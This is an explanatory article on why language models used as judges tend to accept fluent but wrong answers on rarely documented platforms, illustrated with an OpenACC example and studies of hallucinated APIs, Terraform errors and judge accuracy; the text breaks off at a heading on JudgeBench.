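# Why language models used as judges favour fluent answers in specialised technical domains

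## How one language model grades another's technical answers

A judge model, or judge, is a large language model prompted to grade or compare other models' answers. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use it to score new systems on benchmarks and to decide which answers to train a model to prefer. A judge can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a handful.

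The judge is also a language model, so it may be unable to identify the correct answer when a question concerns a software library, hardware platform or programming language that hardly appeared in its training text. Its verdict must then depend on something other than correctness. A common suspicion is that it favours the more fluent answer.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge's input is a prompt. It holds the question, one or more candidate answers, instructions on what to assess, and sometimes a reference answer, which is an answer that the judge should treat as the standard. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the operation as a single function, which in words is:

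(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type of grading, criteria, candidates, references)

The judge's result is a score, a label or a ranking. Its explanation gives reasons for the result, and its feedback suggests improvements. Benchmark tables usually report only the result. Unless someone connects the judge to a tool, it cannot run code and must grade using only the text of the prompt and what it learned in training.

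Li and colleagues list linguistic quality (fluency, grammar, coherence) and content accuracy as separate possible criteria, and they consider accuracy crucial for generated code. A prompt that asks only which answer is "better" leaves the model to decide how much weight to give each. Google warned in October 2026 of a halo effect, in which polished writing and clear formatting raise the scores for unrelated criteria. It recommends using a separate evaluator for each criterion, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

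In single grading, the judge sees one answer and accepts, rejects or scores it. In pairwise grading, it sees two and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows that. In an early systematic study of language models as judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted that single grading can miss subtle differences and that its scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise grading is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so twenty systems make 190 pairs for every question. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4, the most consistent of their three judges, gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They therefore ran each comparison twice and counted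 a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them side by side can produce different results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first in a direct comparison.

How a judge can find a technical fault depends on the grading format. In single grading, it must notice the fault without any hint. In pairwise grading, the other answer may contradict the faulty one and so draw attention to the disputed point, but the judge still has to know which answer is right.

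A reference answer can give the judge knowledge it lacks. Li and colleagues write that without one, satisfactory grading is hard to get in domains where the model lacks relevant knowledge. Some judges are prompted to write their own reference. The Arena-Hard judge, one of several that *JudgeBench* (2024) tested, first answers the question itself and then analyses the two candidates. This can help if the judge is able to answer the question, but a judge that cannot will compare both candidates with its own wrong answer.

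### Why developers use judges for code

Code can instead be graded by running it. A test oracle is a compiler, test suite or simulator that decides mechanically whether code is right, but building one takes work. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 software engineering studies that use language models as judges, gives the example of Pass@k, a common measure that runs generated programs against unit tests. Somebody has to design those tests and set up an environment in which the programs can run. Older automatic measures such as BLEU, which count overlapping wording, avoid this work but need a good reference answer, usually from an expert. Expert grading is slow and expensive, and in a survey cited by the review, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic.

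A language model can judge answers without a test suite or a human expert. Of the 42 studies, 27 used judges to assess generated code, and the number of studies rose from one in 2023 to 26 in the first eight months of 2025. A judge seems especially useful for a rarely documented platform, where tests are scarce and experts are hard to find, but the same shortage makes it hard to check how well the judge performs.

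### What the early validation measured

Confidence in language models as judges comes largely from two collections of human votes that Zheng and colleagues gathered. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, with about 3,000 expert votes on the answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the reply they prefer. It had collected about 30,000 votes after a month. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

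That was a good result for its purpose, which was to approximate human preference in open-ended conversation. Later work kept human preference as the standard. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) treated the Arena votes as ground truth when it measured how well different judges match human judgement, and *FairJudge* (2026) still describes both benchmarks as scalable protocols "based on human preferences and pairwise comparisons".

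A judge can prefer an answer that contains an error even on a familiar subject, as the first figure in the paper by Zheng and colleagues shows. The question is how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One answer is repetitive and says almost nothing. The other is well organised and gives three examples, but the first states that the purchases may push interest rates up, when they actually push them down. GPT-4 preferred the second answer, as most readers would, and called it "relevant and accurate". The preference is defensible, but GPT-4 missed a plain error, and a vote count still records its verdict as a success.

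A judge's 80% agreement rate with human voters in general conversation does not measure how many errors it catches in a specialised field. The voters may not have checked the facts, and only ten of the 80 MT-Bench questions concern coding.

### Error rates, chance agreement and perplexity

Measuring how well a judge detects errors requires answers already known to be right or wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct. If it accepts 15 of 20 wrong answers, the rate is 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong. If it rejects 4 of 80 correct answers, the rate is 5%.

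A judge with exactly these rates agrees with the truth on 81 answers out of 100, which sounds respectable. But 80 of the answers were correct to begin with, so a judge that accepted everything would reach 80. Google's guidance makes this point about lenient judges, according to Lagonsin, and recommends measures that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is the usual one:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

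Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept its overall share of "correct" and "wrong" verdicts but assigned them at random. The lenient judge accepts 91 answers and rejects 9, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.746. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746), or about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Kappa also has a limitation. The table compares the lenient judge with a hypothetical strict judge that grades the same 100 answers.

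| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 15 | 1 |
| False acceptance rate | 75% | 5% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 50% |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 59% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The two judges have nearly equal kappa, but one accepts most faulty answers while the other rejects half of the good ones. This difference shows up only in their false acceptance and false rejection rates. The suspicion that judges favour fluent wrong answers mainly concerns false acceptance.

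Fluency needs a measure too, and perplexity is the one that researchers most often turn to. It expresses how surprising a text is to a particular model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

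If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If the last probability falls to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. A single unfamiliar name can cause such a rise in a short answer, but in a long explanation it is one token among hundreds and barely changes the average. A text with low perplexity has familiar wording but may still be false, and its perplexity may be high for another model.

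### An example from GPU programming

Suppose a user asks how to use OpenACC to copy an array `y` of `n` numbers to a GPU for a calculation and then back. OpenACC is a system of compiler directives, which are lines that a programmer adds to C, C++ or Fortran code to tell the compiler what to run in parallel. The two answers below are invented for illustration.

The terse answer gives one line and no commentary: `#pragma acc parallel loop copy(y[0:n])`.

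The fluent answer takes three paragraphs. It explains that the processor and the GPU often have separate memories, so the data must be copied in both directions, and that the brackets give a starting position and a length. Then it recommends `#pragma acc parallel loop map(tofrom: y[0:n])`.

The explanation is sound and the code is wrong. In version 3.4 of the specification, OpenACC (2025) lists the clauses that a parallel directive accepts. `copy` is among them and `map` is not. The notation `y[0:n]` means the elements from `y[0]` to `y[n-1]`. If the array is not yet on the device, `copy` allocates memory there and transfers the data in when the parallel region begins; at the end it transfers the data out and frees the memory. (Where the processor and the GPU share memory, no transfer is necessary.)

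The `map(tofrom: ...)` clause in the fluent answer would have been correct if the user had asked about OpenMP, a related system of directives. Under OpenMP's *Data-Mapping Attribute Rules, Clauses, and Directives*, `tofrom` copies the original values to the device on entry and copies the device's values back on exit. The reference card for version 6.0, from OpenMP (2026), still lists `map` as a clause of the directives that send work to a device.

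OpenMP and OpenACC are similar enough to be easily confused. LLVM's *OpenMP Extensions for OpenACC*, a page from a widely used compiler project, describes additions to its OpenMP implementation that support OpenACC. According to the page, some OpenACC features could not be translated into OpenMP source code without these additions. So even engineers who build one system on top of the other cannot treat the two names as interchangeable.

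A judge model can reject the fluent answer because of one word, but only if it can recognise valid OpenACC syntax. Otherwise it has no obvious reason to reject the clause, which has a plausible name, appears in a plausible place, and comes with an explanation that is correct as far as it goes. If the model's training text contained a great deal of OpenMP and little OpenACC, it may even assign `map(tofrom:` a higher probability than the correct clause.

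Here, "fluent" describes both the full explanation and the familiar code. To find out which one affects the verdict, an experimenter would have to vary them independently, for instance by attaching the three paragraphs of explanation to the correct clause and none to the wrong one.

### The claim under test

The claim is that a judge model favours the fluent answer because it lacks knowledge of the subject. This causal claim goes beyond saying that judges make mistakes in specialised fields or that they favour good prose.

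In an invented example, a judge picks the wrong answer in 40% of OpenACC pairs when the wrong answer is the polished one. If it also errs in 40% of pairs when the correct answer is the polished one, polish has no effect and the judge is merely inaccurate. If it errs in only 10% of those pairs, style accounts for a gap of 30 percentage points. But if the same gap appears on everyday Python questions that the judge can answer by itself, it favours polished answers in every field, and ignorance of OpenACC doesn't explain the gap. The claim that judges favour fluent answers because they lack specialised knowledge requires a wider gap where the judge lacks that knowledge, and the gap should narrow when someone supplies it.

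Early judges certainly had a general preference for style. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, adding length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The questions were general, so a judge needed no specialist knowledge to spot the padding. These models are long out of date, but the test shows that a judge's preference for longer answers to specialised questions is poor evidence that it doesn't know the subject, unless that preference is compared with its preference in a familiar field.

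In their mathematics test, GPT-4 judged ten questions, each with the candidate answers in both orders. It passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 when it was given a reference answer. The researchers found that GPT-4 could solve basic problems that it graded wrongly, and they attributed the failure to the candidate answers, which had misled it. A reference answer can therefore correct a verdict even when the judge is able to solve the problem itself.

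A judge that does not recognise `copy(y[0:n])` might instead reject it as an error, regardless of how well either answer explains its code. In pairwise grading, this looks the same as a preference for fluency, since the OpenMP answer wins either way. Single grading can separate the two, because a judge that distrusts unfamiliar code will fail the correct answer even without a more polished one to compare it with.

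## What models write about interfaces they have rarely seen

Real models, like the fluent OpenACC answer, produce code that looks right but that the platform does not accept. In one test, CodeGemma-7B, a code model from Google, had to complete a short Python program for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The program stopped just before a function call, whose purpose was given in a comment as "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment". The model wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist in Azure's library. The correct function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

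Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) give this example in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. The invented function name is almost a copy of the comment, and it matches the request more closely than the correct name does. Someone who had never used the library would probably choose it.

### How sparse training data leads to invented names

Such an error probably arises because the model's training text contains few or no examples of the function but many of neighbouring functions and similar platforms. The model has therefore learned what names usually look like, but not this function's exact name and parameters. When it continues the program, it gives the highest probabilities to tokens that fit the general pattern, and so produces a plausible name or parameter that does not exist.

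Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, offer a similar explanation for errors in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure. Public Terraform code is full of project-specific names and reusable modules, so a model learns patterns that the platform does not define. It may also carry common settings from one component to another. The researchers inferred this from the errors and did not examine the model's training data.

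Models may do worse on things they have rarely seen than on things they have never seen. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about fabricated artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often about the fabricated items and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right. They did not run this comparison on code, but a rarely used function would leave similar traces.

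### Valid calls to rare and common functions

Jain and colleagues built the CloudAPIBench benchmark to measure the effect of frequency. It has 622 Python tasks for Azure and AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. Each task stops just before a function call, as in the example above.

The researchers estimated how often each function appeared in models' training data by using The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models. They selected the files related to AWS or Azure and counted how often these defined or called a function of the same name. A count of 0 to 10 was low frequency, 11 to 100 medium, and 101 or more high. The researchers acknowledge some noise in the counts, and a public collection can only approximate a commercial model's training data.

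They then tested whether each generated call was valid by making a stub for every function, an empty function with the same name and parameters, and checking whether Python could match the call to it. A call fails if it uses an invented function name or an unknown parameter, or leaves out a required one. The test does not check whether the values make sense, so a valid call can still do the wrong thing.

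The table gives the percentage of valid calls for four of the twelve models that Jain and colleagues tested. It also includes HumanEval, a set of short general Python problems, for comparison.

| Model | HumanEval | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.20 | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.45 | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 44.15 | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 |
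| CodeGemma-2B | 27.28 | 79.51 | 26.67 | 4.49 |

GPT-4o was far better than DeepSeekCoder-33B at general programming, but it led by less than four points on rare functions. Complexity is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers chose functions with a similar range of required parameters in each frequency group. They also found that StarCoder2-15B's perplexity on the correct call was higher when the function was rare. These are 2024 models, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the pattern held for all twelve.

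### When documentation helps and when it hurts

The researchers let the models look up unfamiliar functions, as a programmer would. Each model first wrote a trial call, and a search program used that call to find documentation for similar functions. The model then tried again with the documentation in its prompt.

The content of the documentation made a large difference. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, wrote valid calls in 41.80% of all tasks without help. It reached 52.73% when given the correct function's name, and 86.82% when also given a list of required and optional parameters. The full documentation was about thirteen times as long but added only two percentage points. The model mostly lacked the exact form of the call.

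Those figures are for a search that always finds the right page. In the main comparison, the researchers deliberately used a search that returned one page and was right only half the time. GPT-4o's rate of valid calls rose from 38.58% to 47.94% on rare functions but fell from 93.66% to 54.63% on common ones, because wrong pages led the model away from calls it had made correctly without the search.

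The remedy was to retrieve documentation only when the model seemed to need it. The model got documentation if its trial call named a function that was not in an index of existing ones, or if it gave any token in the function's name a probability below 0.8. GPT-4o then used documentation for 50.56% of rare functions but only 3.41% of common ones. Its rate of valid calls rose to 55.43% for rare functions and 94.15% for common ones. Across all tasks, it scored 8.20 points higher than it did without documentation.

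Confidence in the function name tracked correctness for a range of models, so a model's probabilities can show that it lacks knowledge even when the finished code shows no doubt. The index check alone is weaker because it cannot catch a real function used in the wrong place.

### Terraform scores, then and now

A Terraform file describes the components a user wants, such as a database or a network, and the settings of each. Every cloud provider defines the available components and the settings they accept, and AWS alone has more than 1,000 component types. IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model can turn a plain-English request into a Terraform file. The file must pass Terraform's own checks and satisfy a policy, a small program that tests whether the file describes what the user wanted.

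GPT-4 succeeded on 19.36% of the IaC-Eval tasks but 86.6% of a demanding set of Python problems. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) and *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) both cite this contrast as evidence that infrastructure code is much harder for models.

Part of the gap came from flaws in the benchmark. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran its reference solutions, only 59% completed Terraform's planning step, which works out what Terraform would create. They also found that 117 of the 458 policies contained errors or were too strict. After they repaired the benchmark, GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, still succeeded on only 27.1% of tasks.

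Newer models do considerably better. In July 2026 Jouini published results on a modernised version with 186 tasks. In one attempt without documentation, GPT-4o solved 41.4% and GPT-5.4 solved 62.4%. With tools for looking up documentation, GPT-4o reached 70.4%, more than GPT-5.4 solved without it.

Models still sometimes write invalid syntax or settings. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested models on 17 AWS scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks. Terraform accepted 85.3% of the files from GPT-5.4, 80.4% from Claude Opus and 78.6% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the accepted files failed during planning, and many had security faults.

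### Invented, outdated and borrowed code

To find out which mistakes led to such scores, Nekrasov and colleagues classified 774 error messages from GPT-4o's Terraform files. Only 12 concerned basic syntax. About 95% were schema errors, meaning the file broke the AWS provider's rules on which components and settings exist or are required.

The most common error, with 326 cases, was using an argument (a named setting) that the component did not accept. Another 104 errors involved blocks (groups of settings), and 44 involved whole component types. The researchers searched the provider's change history from 2017 to 2025 to see whether these elements had once been valid, and found no sign of that for 94.8% of the arguments, 98.1% of the blocks and all 44 component types. Outdated knowledge therefore explained very few of these errors.

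The search looked only at entries that mentioned the same type of component, so an argument that is valid for a neighbouring component would still count as invented. Some of the 94.8% may therefore be real arguments from neighbouring components, which would fit the researchers' suggestion that models apply common settings too widely.

Borrowing is easier to see when the borrowed element is itself valid. One request was for a serverless cluster on MSK, Amazon's message-streaming service, but GPT-4o wrote `aws_msk_cluster`, the ordinary type, instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. The request also mentioned three broker nodes, which may have pushed the model towards the ordinary type. Terraform accepted the file because the component exists. The OpenMP clause in the OpenACC answer is a similar mistake, but a compiler would reject it.

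Outdated code can also pass Terraform's checks, since the provider usually keeps old features working for a time after deprecating them. The researchers found 42 errors in files that Terraform accepted but that did not meet the request. Ten involved an outdated component and 14 a component of the wrong type. Errors from old knowledge are thus a much larger share of the errors that pass Terraform's checks than of those that fail them, where their share is small.

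The failures on CloudAPIBench were similar. Of GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare functions, 53% used a function that does not exist, 34% used the correct function with the wrong parameters, and 13% used a different existing function.

Stronger models invent fewer properties. Jouini reports that invented properties accounted for 27 of the 69 failures that remained for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model, but only 2 of the 29 for GPT-4o, after both had received documentation and up to three chances to correct their files. The small model could learn from Terraform's error messages that a setting was wrong, but not which setting was right.

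The problem extends beyond cloud platforms. The coding part of *HALLUHARD* has 200 three-turn conversations in Python, Scala, R and Elixir. Fan and colleagues counted an answer as faulty if it contained an invented package, import or function call. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave faulty answers 32.2% of the time without web search and 15.8% with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 25.7% without search and 29.0% with it. Invented function calls outnumbered the other two kinds. The researchers suspect this is because names appear all over the web, while details of a function's behaviour appear mainly in its documentation. GPT-5-mini with web search labelled the answers, so these rates also depend on a judge model.

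### Which errors an outsider could notice

A careful reader can spot some of these errors without knowing the platform, such as a variable that the program uses but never defines. But an invented import looks exactly like a real one to anyone who doesn't know which packages exist.

In *Delulu*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven languages. The completions in each pair differ only in one method name, parameter, variable or import. The researchers ran both versions and kept a pair only if the correct one worked and the other produced the expected error. They then asked eight judge models about each completion separately. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it accepted the correct version and rejected the invented one.

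Success ranged from 52.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 98.1% of pairs with undefined variables but 83.4% of those with invented imports, and GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 96.2% and 75.4%. Models that had to write the missing code also did worse on imports. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote working code for 84.5% of all gaps and 77.1% of those involving imports.

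The success rates do not estimate how well judges do on ordinary code, because the researchers selected pairs that had already misled other judges. The invented completions also came from a model instructed to make them plausible. On the other hand, the libraries were popular, and a judge would presumably know even less about a rare platform.

Plausibility also varies within each kind of error. In a follow-up paper, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) contrast a method called `doFakeStuff`, which almost anyone would question, with inventions that all three of their judges accepted. Invented names that follow the platform's naming conventions are hard to detect, and pattern completion tends to produce such names.

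The table sets out what a reader would need in order to notice each kind of error.

| Error | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable | A variable that the program uses but never defines | The rest of the program |
| Invented name | `get_latest_upgrade_details` in Azure's library | A list of the functions that exist |
| Invented field | An argument that a Terraform component does not accept | The component's list of settings |
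| Outdated version | A deprecated component that Terraform still accepts | The platform's version history |
| Rule borrowed from a sibling platform or component | An OpenMP clause in OpenACC code, or `aws_msk_cluster` for a serverless cluster | Knowledge of how the siblings differ |

An outsider can sometimes spot a mistake by comparing the answer with the question, for example by noticing that the user wanted something serverless and that the word is missing from the answer. This doesn't work for an invented field, because its name usually describes exactly what the user wants.

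### Rarity, newness, privacy and difficulty

A low score in a specialised domain doesn't prove that the platform is rare. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?*, tested ten models on DomainCodeBench, a benchmark of 2,400 tasks from 12 areas of software development. GPT-4 was far ahead on HumanEval, but DeepSeekCoder-33B beat it in ten of the 12 areas. Every model scored higher on blockchain software than on web development, even though web development is a common subject. The researchers scored the code by its similarity to a reference solution and did not run it, so the rankings are weak evidence of correctness.

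In the study's analysis of failures, annotators recorded every cause they found in each faulty output, so the frequencies overlap. The most common cause, with a frequency of 0.97, was not knowing the project's background, including functions its developers had written for their own use. Unfamiliar libraries had a frequency of 0.77, unfamiliar algorithms or workflows 0.66, and weak command of a rarely used programming language only 0.02.

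Public training text does not contain the internal functions of a closed project, even when they are simple and used daily inside a company. Public documentation cannot help either, so the developer has to supply the project's own code. Jouini found a related problem in the Terraform benchmark, where some policies required particular labels that the request never mentioned. After GPT-4o had corrected its files, 14 policy failures remained, and 11 of them disappeared once the model could read the policy.

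A function released last month has few public examples, but so does an old function that hardly anyone uses, and CloudAPIBench puts both in its low-frequency group. The new function may become common by the time developers train the next model, while the old one may stay rare. Documentation can help with both if it describes the version in use. *Delulu* leaves out deprecated functions, so it does not measure how well judges recognise outdated code.

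Models still often fail when they have all the information they need. Tarasova and colleagues asked models to modify existing projects that describe AWS infrastructure in general-purpose languages such as Python, and gave them the whole project each time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, fully solved 34 of the 100 tasks, but its code passed 53.1% of the individual tests, so it often got only part of a solution right.

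Jouini's results for two AWS services show that help makes up for a lack of knowledge more fully than it overcomes difficulty. Lex, a service for building chatbots, requires an unusual arrangement of nested settings. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved at most one of the eight Lex tasks under any method, while GPT-4o with documentation solved all eight. IAM, which controls who may access what, is central to AWS, and CloudAPIBench lists one of its functions as high frequency, but its permissions involve chains of components that must refer to one another correctly. Even with documentation, repeated attempts and the text of the policy, GPT-4o solved only 72% of the IAM tasks.

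## Why a judge that cannot answer a question grades it badly

A model with a gap in its knowledge may invent a function when it writes an answer, and may overlook an invented function when it grades another model's answer. To test whether such gaps affect grading, a researcher can first ask the judge each question, then compare its grading on the questions it got right with its grading on those it got wrong.

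### An experiment with finance questions

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with a reference answer for each. In one conversation, the first question is how IFRS 16, an accounting standard for leases, treats low-value assets. The second is how a two-year lease of telephones, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects the accounts after nine months. The expense is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but recognising that it is the right calculation requires knowing that the standard counts telephones as low-value assets and lets the company spread the lease cost evenly.

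The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which come with reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of the reference answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. The researchers corrected the faulty references before using them.

Six models from 2024 each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a single wrong step was enough to fail it. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, grading both single answers and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

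The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels in pairwise grading. The first figure in each cell is for questions the judge answered correctly, and the second is for questions it failed.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
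| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was worse at grading the questions it had answered incorrectly. Phi 4's kappa of −0.08 is within the margin of error of chance.

Using its own answer as the reference helped GPT-4o grade questions it could answer. On questions it had failed, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error overlap. With an expert's reference, its kappa on those failed questions reached 0.83. Judges like Arena-Hard's, which answer the question themselves before grading, therefore risk grading worse when they can't answer it correctly.

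Judges grading single answers also did worse on questions they had failed themselves. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had failed, and Llama's was 0.61 and 0.13. These figures are harder to compare than the pairwise results, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and other models probably also fail the questions the judge fails. The pairwise results avoid this problem because each pair contains one right answer and one wrong one.

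### What made a reference useful

An expert's reference answer could make up for a weaker judge. In single grading across all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when given expert references, while GPT-4o had 0.47 without any.

To find out why references help, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and varied the reference. Averaged over the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the expert's reference and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own correct answer. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with an expert's reference edited to be wrong. So a model's reference is nearly as good as an expert's if someone has checked it. A subtly wrong reference is worse than none because judges then fail correct answers that disagree with it, though GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference.

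Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was particularly large when they had no reference answer or used one they had written. One likely reason is that the missing knowledge that caused the mistake also prevents the judge from detecting it.

The human labels behind all of these results have a weakness, because the graders were shown the expert's reference and told to grade as if it were correct. When a judge has the same reference, some of its high agreement with the graders must come from that shared source. An error in a reference would also widen the gap in agreement between answered and failed questions. A judge that answered correctly would be marked as failing the question, and its correct verdicts would then count as disagreements.

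The professionals spent about an hour on each question and its reference, so such errors are probably uncommon. However, one published reference uses a property value nearly $6,000 below the one in the question, although the final percentage comes out the same.

### Separating ignorance from difficulty

The questions a judge answers incorrectly are also harder on average, and difficulty alone could lower its agreement with experts. A hard question may need a long answer with many steps, and a judge might fail to follow them even if it knows the subject. Krumdick and colleagues did not compare equally hard questions.

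With expert references, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions and pairs of answers, so the answers themselves were not too hard to compare. But a reference supplies missing facts and also saves the judge from doing the calculation, and either or both could explain the rise.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, controlled for difficulty. They had 15 models answer more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, with 64 attempts at each question. They measured each question's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. The same models then judged one another's answers without reference answers.

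On questions of medium difficulty, with success rates of 40% to 50%, models that were better at answering were also better at judging, with a correlation above 0.9. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the link between the two abilities. On hard questions, with success rates of 10% to 30%, the link nearly vanished. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, with chance level at 0.5. It levelled off at around 0.65 in mathematics, even for the better models, and stayed flat in the other two fields. However, the study compares each judge's grading with its average ability, not with whether it could answer the particular question.

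As questions became harder, the judges rejected more of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. The judges tended to work out their own solution and compare the candidate answer with it. The researchers used another language model to look for mistakes in these solutions, and it found them in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard questions. A judge that cannot answer a question may therefore reject a correct answer because it conflicts with the judge's own wrong answer.

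How often a judge accepted a wrong answer depended on which model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution.

Matching questions by how hard people find them would be a poor substitute for this kind of control. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of text summaries, found that model judges and human judges have difficulty with substantially different cases.

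### When checking is easier than answering

There is a good argument that a judge need not be able to answer a question to grade it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them is easy. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking an answer is also easier than finding one for language models. A correct answer must satisfy every condition of the problem, and checking a wrong one can reveal the condition it breaks.

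Some evidence from mathematics supports this. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. When each model judged its own solutions, it consistently labelled a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right.

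That is a low bar, however, since a judge that accepted every step would label exactly as many correctly as the solution got right.

Weaker judges approved nearly every step, right or wrong. Pandit and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. Judges that were worse at mathematics were generally more lenient, and the researchers suggest that a judge may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check solutions.

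This is the opposite of the error that Zhou and colleagues found on hard questions. The form of the answer may explain the difference. Their questions had short final answers, which a judge could compare with its own result. Most of the olympiad problems required an open-ended argument, and a judge that cannot find a fault in a step has no result of its own to check the argument against. A judge that cannot answer a question can therefore make either error, depending on whether it has formed a wrong answer or has none.

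*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a more recent study, compared five judges with human graders and supports the view that checking is easy. The small open model GPT-OSS-120B was no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof passes, at about a hundredth of the cost. The expensive judges were better only at ranking proofs by quality.

Most of the evidence of an error in a proof is on the page. A judge can spot a contradiction between two lines by reading them, and it can redo a calculation. It can also spot some faults in code by reading it, such as an undefined variable.

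Whether OpenACC has a `map` clause is a different kind of question, because a judge cannot answer it by reasoning about GPUs or the user's request. The people who wrote the specification could have chosen either way. A judge must have learned the answer or have the specification in its prompt. The *Delulu* results fit this distinction, since even the best judge there did worse on invented imports than on undefined variables.

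Checking a fact may still be somewhat easier than supplying it, because a model might recognise a name that it could not have produced on its own. Pairwise grading gives the model the best chance of recognising the right name because it places that name next to the wrong one.

### JudgeBench, then and now
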